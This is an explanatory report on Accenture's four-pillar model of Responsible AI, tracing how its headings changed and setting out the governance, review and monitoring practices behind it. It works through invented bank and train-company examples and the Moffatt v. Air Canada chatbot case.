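# The four-pillar model of Responsible AI: organisational, operational, technical and reputational

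## What the four-pillar model is and where it came from

The consultancy Accenture published the four-pillar model of Responsible AI in March 2021. The model divides the work a company must do to use artificial intelligence responsibly into four parts. Roughly, the organisational pillar covers people, the operational pillar covers procedures, the technical pillar covers the AI systems, and the reputational pillar covers what the company publicly says it stands for. Accenture aimed the model at companies that had already written ethical principles for AI but were finding it hard to act on them.

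### Terms

Responsible AI has no agreed definition. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Stanford University and Accenture, notes that many definitions list practices without explaining what the practices have in common. Accenture has also changed its own definition. In *4 steps to developing responsible AI* (2019), Zhu, then chairman of Accenture Greater China, described designing, building and deploying AI in a way that empowers people and businesses and affects customers and society fairly. Accenture's report to the United Nations Global Compact for 2020 kept most of that wording and added "good intention". By 2024, the short definition no longer mentioned intention or fairness. *From compliance to confidence*, Accenture's own report on the Stanford survey, defines Responsible AI as deliberate action to create value and build trust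 by protecting against AI's potential risks.

All three versions include the company's own gain in the definition. A workable definition covering all three is that Responsible AI is the practice of designing, deploying and using AI so that it creates value while the company controls the risks to other people and itself.

A principle is a short statement of what a company wants from its AI, such as fairness or transparency. AI governance means the rules, roles and records that determine who may approve an AI system, who checks it, and who is responsible when it goes wrong. A pillar, as consultants use the word, is a heading that groups related tasks, and it implies that every group is necessary. A maturity stage is a level on a scale of how fully a company has put Responsible AI into practice. In Accenture's 2024 report, a company at the lowest of the four stages has written its principles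 but has no established process for managing the risks of its models.

A made-up case shows why that stage is low. Suppose a bank that uses a model to decide on loans adopts the principle that its AI will treat customers fairly. The principle does not specify which customers to compare, on what measure, or how large a gap is too large. One of the bank's data scientists might compare how often the model approves men and women. Another might compare how often it rejects men and women who would have repaid. Both could be acting in good faith and still reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

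The principle takes effect when the bank turns it into a procedure. Before release, the team compares approval rates for men and women with similar incomes and debts. If the gap exceeds two percentage points, the model goes to a named reviewer outside the team, who can block it. The team files the result and repeats the test every quarter. With a written procedure, people can challenge specifics such as the two-point threshold, and an auditor can check whether the bank followed it.

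### The 2021 report

"Responsible AI: From principles to practice", a report by three Accenture employees, introduced the model. Ray Eitel-Porter led the firm's Responsible AI work worldwide, Medb Corcoran was a managing director at its research laboratories, and Patrick Connolly managed research at its innovation centre in Dublin. The Japanese page for the report, Accenture's *責任あるAI* (2021), is dated 30 March 2021.

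The authors also wrote *Responsible AI*, a short summary for techUK, the British technology trade association. It opens with a survey of risk managers, 58% of whom named AI as the biggest potential cause of unintended consequences over the following two years. Only 11% said they were fully capable of assessing the risks of adopting AI across a whole organisation. To find out what explained such figures, the authors spoke to Responsible AI practitioners from 19 organisations on four continents. They concluded that some of these organisations had struggled to develop any systematic way of putting principles into practice.

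Their explanation was that companies underestimate both the technical complexity of the task and how much people and processes have to change. They attributed the finding that companies struggle to their analysis of the interviews, but the explanation to Accenture's experience. The model therefore rests on a consultant's judgement, which may be sound but which the interviews do not independently establish.

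Each pillar got a one-line definition. Under the organisational pillar, a company should "democratise new ways of working" and help people and machines work together, which in practice means roles, skills, training and a way for staff to raise concerns. Under the operational pillar, it should set up governance and systems "that enable AI to flourish", that is, decide who reviews, approves, records and monitors AI projects. Under the technical pillar, it should make its systems and platforms trustworthy and explainable by design. Under the reputational pillar, it should state its Responsible AI mission and tie that mission to its values and to ethical limits.

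These aims are so loose that nobody could inspect a company and report whether its governance enables AI to flourish. The bank's loan model makes the four pillars easier to tell apart. Running the fairness test is technical work. The rule that a large gap goes to an outside reviewer is operational. Whether the data scientist knows how to run the test and feels free to report a bad result is organisational, and the public promise of fair treatment is reputational. If the bank runs the test but no reviewer has the power to block a release, nobody has to act on the result.

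Accenture similarly wrote in a letter to an American standards agency later in 2021 that people can use a biased model fairly and an unbiased one unethically. On that view, a company has to examine the business process around a model as well as the model itself, and a scheme with only a technical pillar would leave out the business process.

The report came with a commercial tool, a set of 25 questions that Accenture uses to help clients compare their motives, difficulties and maturity with those of their peers. This benchmark describes maturity in terms of people, process and technology, a much older trio in management consulting, instead of the four pillars, and it has no separate heading for reputation.

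Accenture's documents are the primary sources for what the model says, but Accenture sells Responsible AI services, so their claims that the model works come from an interested party. One such claim, in the techUK summary, is that companies with the right structures in place from the start achieve nearly three times the return on their AI investments. Those structures include more than Responsible AI, so even if the figure is accurate, it does not measure the contribution of Responsible AI alone.

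### How the authors arrived at four

The techUK summary leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the interviews. It does not give the number of people interviewed, the names or sizes of their employers, the interview questions, or the method used to analyse the answers. It also does not include any of the 25 benchmark questions or explain how Accenture scores them.

Part of the method may be public elsewhere. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), an academic paper co-written by Rumman Chowdhury of Accenture, reports semi-structured interviews with industry practitioners about what helps and hinders Responsible AI inside companies. In a semi-structured interview, the researcher prepares topics but lets the conversation move beyond them. The subject and timing are close enough that the 2021 report may have used the same interviews. If so, the interview method is published,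 but that would still not explain how the interviews led to these four headings.

Accenture has given two accounts of where the four pillars came from. Its web text for the report says that conversations with practitioners revealed "organizational, operational, technical and reputational challenges". In the techUK summary, the authors say they defined the pillars from their experience of delivering Responsible AI work to clients. The second account is more believable, because Chowdhury was already using three of the four names in 2019, before the report. The authors probably sorted what practitioners told them under headings they already had. That is a reasonable way to organise a consultancy report, but it means the interviews cannot count as evidence that the headings are the right ones.

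### How the division changed

In March 2019 Chowdhury, then Accenture's global lead for Responsible AI, described four pillars to journalists in Washington, WashingtonExec reported. Her technical pillar covered explainable AI and interfaces for collaboration between people and machines. The governance pillar covered accountability, traceable algorithms, and senior groups that set a company-wide threshold for bias. The organisational pillar was about hiring the right people, giving them good data, and getting data scientists to work with lawyers. The reputational pillar, which she also called brand, was about understanding the risk to a company's name from the AI it was considering.

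The 2021 version renamed the governance pillar "operational" but kept its contents mostly the same. The reputational pillar kept its name but changed in meaning. In 2019 it meant judging how a particular product might affect the company's reputation, and Chowdhury pointed out that problems sometimes come from a product's design rather than from biased data. In 2021 it meant stating a mission and anchoring it to values. A bank could easily publish such a mission without considering how press coverage of its loan model might affect its reputation.

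Chowdhury's colleagues were meanwhile using other four-part divisions of Responsible AI. In June 2019, Zhu listed governance, design, monitoring and reskilling. That October, Liongosari (2019) listed organisation and governance; people and culture; business processes; and technology in *A Practical Framework and Approach to Responsible AI*, a set of conference slides from Accenture Labs. Liongosari put fairness testing under business processes, whereas the 2021 model classed it as technical.

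The March 2021 version lasted less than six months as the firm's standard list. In September the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency mentioned above, was collecting advice for a framework on managing AI risk. Accenture's *Comments to National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2021) presented the firm's Responsible AI framework as four pillars with new names:

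- principles and governance, which turns guiding principles into processes, roles and responsibilities;
- risk, policy and control, which manages risks and keeps the company in line with regulation on data and AI ethics;
- technology and enablers, which supplies the tools and techniques;
- culture and training, which teaches employees to apply all this in their daily work.

Much of the old operational pillar had split into two parts, one of which now mentioned compliance. Legal developments are a plausible reason. In March the authors had remarked that companies had few standards or regulations to guide them, and in April the European Commission proposed its Artificial Intelligence Act, which the September letter cites. The reputational pillar was no longer a separate heading. An undated web page, Accenture's *AI ethics & governance*, defines the same four headings at greater length and places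 the Responsible AI mission, the core of the old reputational pillar, under principles and governance.

These names stayed in use for a while. In *How executives can prioritize ethical innovation and data safety in A.I.*, Gill's (2022) report for Fortune on one of the magazine's events, Eitel-Porter lists the pillars as principles and governance, policies and controls, technology and platforms, and culture and training. He said they "basically came from our engagement with a number of clients".

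The 2024 survey replaced the four-part division with two main scores for each company, one organisational and one operational. Reuel and colleagues adapted their list of system-level concerns from the European Commission's expert group on AI, and cited documents from PwC, an Accenture competitor, for governance, leadership and culture. They did not derive the scores from the four pillars. Accenture's report on the same survey offered clients five priorities, and a later playbook by Accenture and the World Economic Forum has nine "plays".

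The table compares the main versions. The matches are approximate because no version defines its headings precisely enough for an exact match.

| Pillar in March 2021 | Chowdhury, March 2019 | Accenture's letter, September 2021 (nearly the same in 2022) | Reuel and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational | Organisational | Culture and training | Organisational score (leadership, culture, training) |
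| Operational | Governance | Principles and governance; risk, policy and control | Organisational score (governance, risk management, monitoring) |
| Technical | Technical | Technology and enablers | Operational score (measures applied to AI systems) |
| Reputational | Reputational/brand | Mostly principles and governance | No separate score; damage to the brand is one of the risks on the survey's list |

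### Two meanings of "operational"

The word "operational" in the table changes meaning between 2021 and 2024. In 2021 it referred to governance, meaning the committees, approvals and records that surround an AI project. In 2024 it referred to mitigation measures, the steps that lower a named risk in a system, such as correcting bias or red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses). Governance had moved under "organisational". Connolly helped write both documents, so the change did not come from two teams unaware of each other's vocabulary.

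Accenture reported in 2024 that operational maturity was a big weakness for most companies and organisational maturity a relative strength. The companies surveyed rated their governance fairly highly but had put few of the concrete safeguards fully into practice. A reader who has the 2021 pillars in mind would wrongly conclude that companies are good with people and bad at governance.

To avoid confusion, this report uses separate names for the 2021 pillars and the 2024 maturity scores. The "operational pillar" means governance processes. The "operational maturity score" is the share of relevant mitigation measures that a company has fully in place, and is closest to the technical pillar. The "organisational pillar" means people and ways of working, while the "organisational maturity score" covers governance and risk management as well as leadership and training.

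### A checklist, not a theory

The pillars are a working checklist, which consultants revise as clients bring them new problems. The repeated renaming over five years is one sign of this. A theory of Responsible AI would explain how the pillars affect one another. It might include a testable prediction, for instance that companies with strong tests and weak governance fail in a particular way. None of Accenture's versions includes such a prediction, and Accenture did not change the headings in response to a study showing that the old ones were wrong.

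The model can still be useful as a checklist. Governance, technology and people appear under various names in every version from 2019 to 2024, while reputation appears only in some. This is some reason to think that companies, or at least those that hire Accenture, really do have trouble in those three areas, but it doesn't show that four is the right number of pillars. At the Fortune event in 2022, Naba Banerjee, a director at Airbnb, proposed a fifth pillar, the money to pay for the other four. Eitel-Porter agreed that the work is very hard to do without money. The model provides no way to decide whether funding should count as a pillar.

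## The organisational pillar: roles, training and the freedom to object

Accenture's one-line definition of the organisational pillar gives a company little to act on, but the firm's staff have described its parts elsewhere. In their account, a senior executive backs and funds the Responsible AI work, and named employees have it in their job descriptions. Data scientists work with lawyers and business staff. Employees get training suited to their jobs, and they can report a problem without damaging their careers.

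### The parts of the pillar

The executive sponsor comes first because everything else takes money and time. Accenture asks leaders to treat Responsible AI as critical to the business and to require training for every employee. At the bank with the loan model, sponsorship is tested when the data scientists find a three-point gap a week before launch. The sponsor has to be willing to move the launch date, because a two-point threshold backed only by speeches about fairness probably won't be enforced.

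One practitioner interviewed for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* kept running into the question "Whose job is this?" To answer it, the bank has to name who runs the test, who reviews a bad result and who makes the final decision. It also has to give these people time for these tasks during working hours.

Caryn Tan, a Responsible AI strategy manager at Accenture, argued for mixed teams in TechHQ's *Responsible AI takes more than good intentions*. Lawyers tend to notice data protection and liability, business staff notice what could drive customers away, and data scientists may feel that both are stifling their work. Tan expected them to reach more balanced decisions by working together. In practice they often struggle to understand one another. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners.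 Many described engineers who could not explain the results of a fairness audit to managers, or lawyers and ethicists who could not turn a policy into instructions for engineers.

Accenture recommends training that varies with seniority. Senior leaders learn why the subject matters, so they can set the tone. Middle managers learn which problems could arise in their projects and what the company's procedures are. Data scientists learn that controlling bias is difficult and takes specialist skills.

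The review by Deng and colleagues gives examples of what happens without such training. In one study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the sex column from their data, although a model can often infer sex from other columns, such as occupation. In another, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. An attendance list would not show the bank whether its data scientists would make these mistakes. It would learn more by giving them a practice model with a known fault and counting how many find it.

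### Fire wardens and other ways to object

Tan's team at Accenture compared the staff who watch for AI problems to fire wardens rather than a police patrol that passes down orders. Like an office fire warden, an AI fire warden is an ordinary employee with extra training. The company trains a member of a development team to spot possible problems and escalate them by a set protocol.

Under one possible protocol for the bank, a warden who sees a suspicious result writes down the result and which customers it could affect, then sends the note to the named reviewer. The reviewer has five working days to answer, and the release is on hold in the meantime. If the reviewer and the product manager disagree, the executive sponsor decides, and the warden gets the decision and the reasons in writing. The details are invented, but any working protocol needs a named recipient, a deadline and a rule about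 what happens to the release in the meantime.

The analogy is weakest for that last rule. An office fire warden can get everyone out of the building, but an AI fire warden can only raise the alarm unless the protocol puts the release on hold.

In her article for TechHQ, Tan also wanted companies to tolerate false alarms, since dealing with one is far better than missing a problem that is getting out of control. She is surely right about serious harms. But false alarms take up reviewers' time, and a reviewer with forty open cases will start closing them without proper checks, so a company that encourages alarms has to pay for enough people to review them.

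Staff need a separate and safer channel for concerns that cannot go through a warden, such as those involving the warden's own manager. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied whistleblowers from 15 industries, in cases from 1978 to 2020, to learn how a government programme for AI whistleblowers should work. They recommend financial rewards, protection, anonymous reporting, advice for people still deciding whether to report, and enough staff and money to run the programme. Apart from the rewards, a company could copy most of this for its own channel.

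Leading AI developers do not always protect employees who raise concerns. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one developer that lets any employee report breaches of its safety policy and promises to track and investigate the reports. The developer guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation, and it scored 25% for its speak-up culture. The law may not protect these employees either. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whistleblower protections are generally weaker for private-sector employees than for public-sector ones, and private companies build most of the large general-purpose models.

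The table lists what a company puts into each part of the pillar, what it should get out, and which records an outsider could ask for. The records are suggestions, not an Accenture standard.

| Part | What goes in | What should come out | Records to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive sponsor | Budget, time and authority to delay a release | Launch dates that move when a test fails | The budget line; launches delayed, and for how long |
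| Named roles | Job descriptions with hours set aside | One person answerable for each decision | Share of AI projects with a named reviewer; performance reviews that count the work |
| Mixed teams | Lawyers, business staff and data scientists, from the design stage on | Problems found while the design is still cheap to change | Date of the first joint meeting; design changes that followed |
| Training by role | Separate courses for leaders, managers and data scientists | Staff who recognise a fault and know whom to tell | Results on practice cases with planted faults |
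| Fire wardens and a safe channel | Trained staff, a protocol and protection from retaliation | Concerns that reach someone with the power to act | Concerns raised; time to an answer; projects changed or stopped; later pay and promotion of people who objected |

A zero in the last row is ambiguous, because the bank's staff may raise no concerns for a year either because its models are fine or because they are afraid to speak up. Chowdhury described a related difficulty to journalists in 2019, as WashingtonExec reported: "It's hard to illustrate the value of something when nothing happens is the goal." An anonymous survey that asks staff whether they would report a problem can help show which explanation is right. The later careers of people who did report one are probably even better evidence.

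### Where to put the work

Companies can place this work in one central team, spread it across business units, or combine a central team with local champions.

*Making the Right Thing* (2025) describes central teams at several technology and consulting firms. In these teams, AI practitioners and experts in the business decide together which AI ideas to pursue, staff the projects and check that they comply with regulation. A central team gathers scarce expertise and can compare projects. When the practitioners in the study assessed several ideas side by side, they often gave priority to ethical risks, and they rejected some ideas mainly on those grounds. Rejecting an idea this early wastes little work because nobody has built anything yet.

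But a central team may have little contact with most of the company's products. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) spoke to a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said that small teams could not keep auditing all of the company's products, and that ethical issues rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised that company in public for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of an ethics team at their company. Six acquaintances are too few to generalise from, but their replies suggest that product managers can be unaware that a central team exists.

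Spreading the work across business units gives it to people who know the product and control its schedule, but everyone may assume someone else is doing it. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in similar jobs about generative AI. Uncertainty and a sense that responsibility was diffuse held participants back from acting on ethical concerns. Colleagues tend to see product managers as gatekeepers who decide what ships, but the product managers saw themselves more as guardrails who uphold standards set by senior leaders. So if leaders have set no standard, a product manager may not feel entitled to invent one. Business units can also end up with different standards, so that the bank's mortgage unit might tolerate a two-point gap while its credit card unit tolerates five.

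The usual compromise is a local champion, a member of a product team who promotes the work there with help from the central team. Accenture's fire wardens are one version. Companies tried this earlier with privacy and security. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, looked at research on those fields and found that enthusiasts tested new practices with their teams but, without institutional power, often achieved only small or one-off changes. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that most research concerns people who already want to lead this work. Methods that help them may not work for colleagues who run into a problem in their everyday jobs.

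A central team is probably enough for a company with a handful of models. A large company needs people inside its product teams, and champions look like the best choice, provided they have paid hours for the work and can escalate concerns without going through their own manager. This is a judgement, since direct comparisons are scarce. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included any controlled experiment.

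### Where the pillar breaks

Some of the best evidence against easy optimism comes from Accenture's own researchers. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Bogdana Rakova, Chowdhury and two colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners in late 2019, from 19 organisations on four continents. Accenture's 2021 report very likely drew on these interviews, since the numbers match.

Fourteen of the 26 interviewees worked on Responsible AI without a team. Eleven did it as volunteers, outside their official jobs. Some volunteers could not work out how to fit it into their performance evaluations, and most interviewees said their employers judged them on work that brings in revenue. Their companies mostly acted under outside pressure, especially from the press. To get attention in meetings, some practitioners asked what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found out.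 A few described stress, and some had left their employers by October 2020. Interviewees were recruited partly through referrals, and 21 of the 26 were in the United States, so the proportions do not describe companies in general. Still, some people were doing this work in 2019 with hardly any of the organisational pillar in place.

Ali and colleagues had more trouble finding people who would talk. They contacted over 150 professionals and completed 25 interviews, 21 of them with people connected to AI ethics work. Many others declined, citing non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who took part said colleagues in product teams were mostly friendly. Conflicts arose when an ethics recommendation threatened a launch date, because product managers controlled the schedule and ethics staff had no authority to require changes.

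Company targets made things harder. One intern had to find evidence that a platform was causing harm and that the company would lose more money by leaving the product alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong. When one ethics worker recommended a fairness toolkit, engineers wanted to know whether the threshold was 80% or 85%, and he often had no answer. The bank's two-point rule would at least have settled that argument, though someone senior would have had to choose and defend it.

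Reorganisations also hurt staff without formal authority, though less obviously. These staff depend on knowing whom to persuade, and they lose those contacts whenever the company reshuffles its teams. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects the company had already tried.

All this leaves the risk with the person who objects. One man, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to become the whistleblower if something went wrong, and he had no protection. Interviewees thought the danger was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were also more likely to feel they had to speak up. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines. Practitioners interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) who kept raising fairness concerns described exhaustion and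 discouragement after colleagues dismissed the concerns as impractical.

Ethics staff have found ways to get things done, but these limit what they can object to. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the United States with recent experience of AI ethics work at technology companies. Many had set up standard documents, tools and release procedures, but these often failed to change the products. Ethics staff did best when they presented a concern as a matter of regulation or product quality. The researchers call the result "minimum viable ethics". If the bank's loan model is accurate and legal but turns away most applicants from one poor district, an employee who can argue only from law and quality has no grounds to object.

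Cost is another obstacle. It was the most frequent problem found in *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (Viganò, Hauser and colleagues, 2025), which drew on interviews with nine practitioners and two academic advisers in Switzerland between June and September 2024, followed by a workshop with 13 people. Companies often had no budget for responsible AI and underestimated how long the work would take. Responsibility was usually scattered across legal, IT and digital responsibility teams, with little interest from top management. One interviewee admitted that a business manager who badly wanted a project to go ahead might look for ways around the checks.

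Viganò and colleagues also ranked the obstacles by how much control a company has over them. Unclear roles and weak internal processes were the most controllable, and outside regulation the least. The study is small and confined to one country, but the ranking is plausible. A company cannot change the law, but it can assign a person and a budget to a task within a month. If it leaves the task unassigned and unfunded for years, inability is unlikely to be the reason.

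Conditions have improved since the early interviews. Deng and colleagues found more dedicated roles and more routine procedures in studies from 2023 onwards, and some companies now count good documentation towards employees' performance targets. Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies they reviewed reported that companies gave Responsible AI lower priority than other AI development, and more than 120 reported a lack of expertise or training. These totals pool work from 2019 to 2025, so they cannot show whether either problem is shrinking. Few of the studies included anyone in Asia.

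The clearest evidence of what helps comes from the survey by Smith and colleagues, in which product managers were up to fourteen times more likely to report some responsible practices where leaders were committed and the organisation had principles. This is a correlation in self-reported data, and companies with committed leaders may differ in other ways. The finding is consistent with the interviews, where product managers could review their own team's work and protect private data without support from above, but needed the organisation's backing for audits and delayed launches.

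### When a company cuts the team

A company can also remove its ethics staff. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) uses public documents to compare four companies. One is Google, which published AI principles in 2018 and invested heavily in oversight. Its treatment of Gebru and another ethics researcher, Margaret Mitchell, later caused public controversy, and the company reportedly restructured its Responsible Innovation teams and cut ethics posts. The study had no interviews or internal records to show whether the ethics work continued elsewhere in the company.

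Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, during wider job cuts. According to the newsletter Platformer, the team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft said it was increasing its overall investment in responsibility work, and it kept its central Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules. Employees told Platformer that the ethics and society team had been the one that helped product designers apply those rules.

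## The operational pillar: how an AI project is reviewed, approved and monitored

The operational pillar consists of written procedures, which can stay in force when a company cuts the team that worked with them. Accenture's staff have described most of these procedures in papers, letters and interviews.

The example in this section is an invented train company that wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about timetables, luggage and refunds. The chatbot will use a language model (software that generates text) rented from a supplier. The table shows how the chatbot moves through the process. The audit trail has its own row, although the company adds to it at every step.

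| Step | Question | Document | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | What is this system, and who owns it? | An entry with the owner, supplier, purpose and data | No manager will take ownership |
| Risk triage | How many people could it affect, and for how long? | A risk rating with reasons | The company has banned this kind of use |
| Impact assessment | Who loses if an answer is wrong, and how much? | A list of possible harms, with a safeguard for each | A serious harm has no workable safeguard |
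| Independent review | Does the evidence support the team's answers? | A signed review with conditions | The reviewer finds wrong refund answers |
| Stage gate | Has the team passed every check? | A release form with the approvers' names | A signature is missing |
| Audit trail | Who decided what, when and why? | A dated log of decisions | Nobody can explain an earlier decision |
| Live monitoring | Do the answers still match the refund rules? | A regular error report | Errors exceed the agreed limit |
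| Incident response | What went wrong, and whom must the company repay? | An incident report | Staff cannot fix the fault while the chatbot is running |

### From inventory to impact assessment

The inventory lists every AI system that the company builds, buys or uses. Arnab Chakraborty, Accenture's Chief Responsible AI Officer, told HFS Research, an industry analyst firm, that many companies cannot produce one. He said that if a company asks what AI it has and gets five different answers, it doesn't have a good handle on its AI. Accenture reported in 2024 that one of its clients, a multinational consumer healthcare company, had no inventory of its high-risk applications.

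An organisation with only a few models can track them in a spreadsheet and leave their upkeep to the original developers. This stops working as the number of models grows and new teams take over existing systems. The train company's entry therefore names an owner in customer service, the supplier, the model version and the document that contains the refund rules. Anyone who later changes that document can look up which systems depend on it.

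Risk triage determines how much scrutiny a project gets. In its 2021 letter to NIST, Accenture proposed sorting uses into low and high risk, with a separate process for each. Its two sample questions were how large the "potentially impacted audience" is and how long the effects on users will last. For the chatbot, the first answer suggests high risk because a wrong refund rule could mislead any customer. The second suggests low risk because most people would get over losing £60 within a few weeks. Accenture gave no rule for combining the answers.

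A third question, whether customers will spend or lose money because of what they read, would settle this case. They will, so the refund answers count as high risk. The company could also launch the chatbot with only timetable and luggage answers, which would probably get a low-risk rating, and add refunds later under full review.

A low rating spares a team most of the later checks, which gives a team in a hurry a reason to understate its risks. Someone outside the team should re-rate a sample of low-risk projects. Many companies seem to be weak at this stage. In Accenture's 2024 survey, 69% of companies reported a fully working framework for managing risk, yet more than half had no systematic process for identifying risks. At least 19% therefore reported a framework but lacked such a process.

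The impact assessment sets out how the system could fail and what would follow. Engineers use a version of this called failure mode and effects analysis. The chatbot could invent a rule, quote last year's rule, or apply the rule for a flexible ticket to a cheap one. If 4,000 customers a month ask about refunds and the chatbot misleads 2% of them, 80 people lose money each month. At £50 each, the total is £4,000. That sum would be small for a large train company, so the assessment has to consider the loss from the customers' side.

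Each failure then needs a safeguard. The main one here is to have the chatbot display the relevant paragraph of the official refund policy instead of writing its own version. Customers with unusual circumstances, such as a death in the family, go to a member of staff.

### Review, trade-offs and the gate

Accenture recommends that a reviewer independent of the team that built the system sign off the data and the model against a detailed set of questions, starting with whether the system should exist at all. Chakraborty added in his interview with HFS Research that a questionnaire is not enough and that companies also need to test their systems with proper tools. For example, the train company's reviewer might ask the chatbot 500 refund questions, some badly worded or misleading, and compare every answer with the policy.

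Questions too large for one reviewer can go to an ethics board, where ethicists and business specialists advise on the company's AI strategy and approve particular uses. Accenture recommended to NIST that a central board make key decisions within a clear chain of command. At the train company, such a board could forbid using customers' messages to predict who would accept a smaller refund, set the highest error rate the company will tolerate, or hear appeals from teams whose projects the reviewer has blocked. But it cannot examine every release, especially if it meets only once a month. Its authority also depends on its terms of reference, because if it can only advise, whoever receives the advice makes the decision.

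The hardest decisions are trade-offs. Suppose the chatbot can settle 70 out of 100 refund questions when it writes its own answers, but gets two of them wrong. When it only displays official text, it settles 50 and gets almost none wrong. Engineers can measure how both versions perform, but not how many extra phone calls are worth taking to avoid one wrong answer. The head of customer service, who has to keep queues short, will probably prefer the first version, and the company's lawyer the second. No law settles this choice, although the law does settle some trade-offs, as when a car insurer has to ignore data showing that women have fewer accidents, even though this makes its prices less accurate.

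Before any disagreement arises, the company has to name the person who will settle it, because once the argument has started, each side will want a judge who shares its view. If nobody has the job, the project will tend to launch on schedule, and the product manager will have decided by default. The train company gives the job to its operations director, who must write down the reasons for the decision.

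None of this necessarily requires new committees. Accenture advised companies that already have risk procedures, such as banks, to add AI to those procedures. Staff already know them, and a second set of committees could compete with the first. Companies in less regulated industries may have to build the structure from scratch.

The stage gate makes the earlier steps binding. Accenture recommends a hard gate, which stops a model from going live until it has passed its checks and its independent review, and reports using one for the models it uses internally. A soft gate would let the product manager launch a model on a promise to finish testing later. At the train company, the release software cannot publish the chatbot until the reviewer has signed electronically.

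At the gate, the team files the code, a description of the training data, its answers to the review questions and the names of the approvers. The train company doesn't have the code or training data for its rented model, so it files the supplier's description and the exact version number. The log also records that the operations director chose the official text over free answers on 12 March, and why. If a customer or regulator challenges the chatbot two years later, the company can reconstruct the decision even if everyone involved has left.

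### After release

An AI system that passes its checks can start giving wrong results within months, even if nobody changes it. Accenture's staff give the example of a hospital whose diagnostic tool suits a young local population. If many older people move into the area, the tool may serve them badly. An automatic alert can warn the team that the patient population has changed.

With the chatbot, the refund rules are more likely to change than the customers are. Suppose the train company shortens the refund deadline and updates its website, but the chatbot keeps giving the old policy. A monitor that only looks for changes in the model would miss this, so the company asks the chatbot 200 standard refund questions every night and compares the answers with the current web page. If any answer contradicts the page, refund answers are switched off until someone has looked into it.

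In Accenture's early 2024 survey, 43% of companies had not fully put their monitoring and control processes into operation, and 52% of companies using generative AI had no monitoring measures for it.

Incident response begins when a wrong answer reaches a customer. The procedure names a duty manager who can switch off refund answers at any hour without asking permission. Staff then search the chat records for other customers who received the same answer, decide how to compensate them, and add the question to the nightly test. Companies often write such plans without assigning people to carry them out. In the same survey, 71% had a response plan for AI-related cybersecurity, but only 40% had designated a team to implement it.

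### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, arose from a chatbot's wrong answer about refunds. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out claims after travel.

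Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the refund within the 90 days and was still writing to the airline the following February. A representative then admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund and argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

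Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

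An independent review before release would have been the best chance to catch the error. The contradictory page was one click away from the chatbot's answer, so comparing the two required no technical skill. If the answer was correct at launch and the policy changed afterwards, a regular comparison like the train company's could have caught it. The decision doesn't show whether the answer was wrong from the start or became wrong later. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the wrong sentence may have come from a language model or from a script written by an employee.

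The failure in incident response is easier to see. By February 2023, Air Canada knew that the answer was misleading and that a customer had relied on it. Someone with the authority to pay could have settled the $880 claim that week, but the airline contested it until February 2024.

An audit trail might also have helped Air Canada, since the case depended partly on whether it had taken reasonable care. The Civil Resolution Tribunal mentioned no evidence of tests or reviews. Records of a serious check that had missed this one answer would have given the airline some evidence of care, though it might still have lost.

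### Accenture's own programme

According to Accenture, its chief executive and general counsel (its top lawyer) sponsor its internal programme, and Chakraborty's office runs it. Chakraborty, the general counsel, the chief technology officer and the head of data and AI oversee a steering committee. Accenture reported in 2024 that over the previous year it had screened thousands of AI uses across the company and completed detailed risk assessments. Its case study of the programme lists standards for buying AI, checks on systems after release, and compulsory training for the 30,000 employees most directly involved with AI.

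The audit committee of Accenture's board also hears about the Responsible AI programme at least once a year, according to the proxy statement the company sent shareholders before its annual meeting (Accenture, 2025). It hears about cybersecurity and data privacy at least twice a year.

As described, the programme covers most of the steps in the table, and few companies describe their arrangements in as much detail. But Accenture's accounts of it do not say how many uses the firm rated high-risk, refused, sent back for changes or withdrew after release, or how many incidents there were. The performance tables in Accenture's *360° Value Report 2025* (2025) include water consumption and the hours staff spent on community projects, but nothing about Responsible AI.

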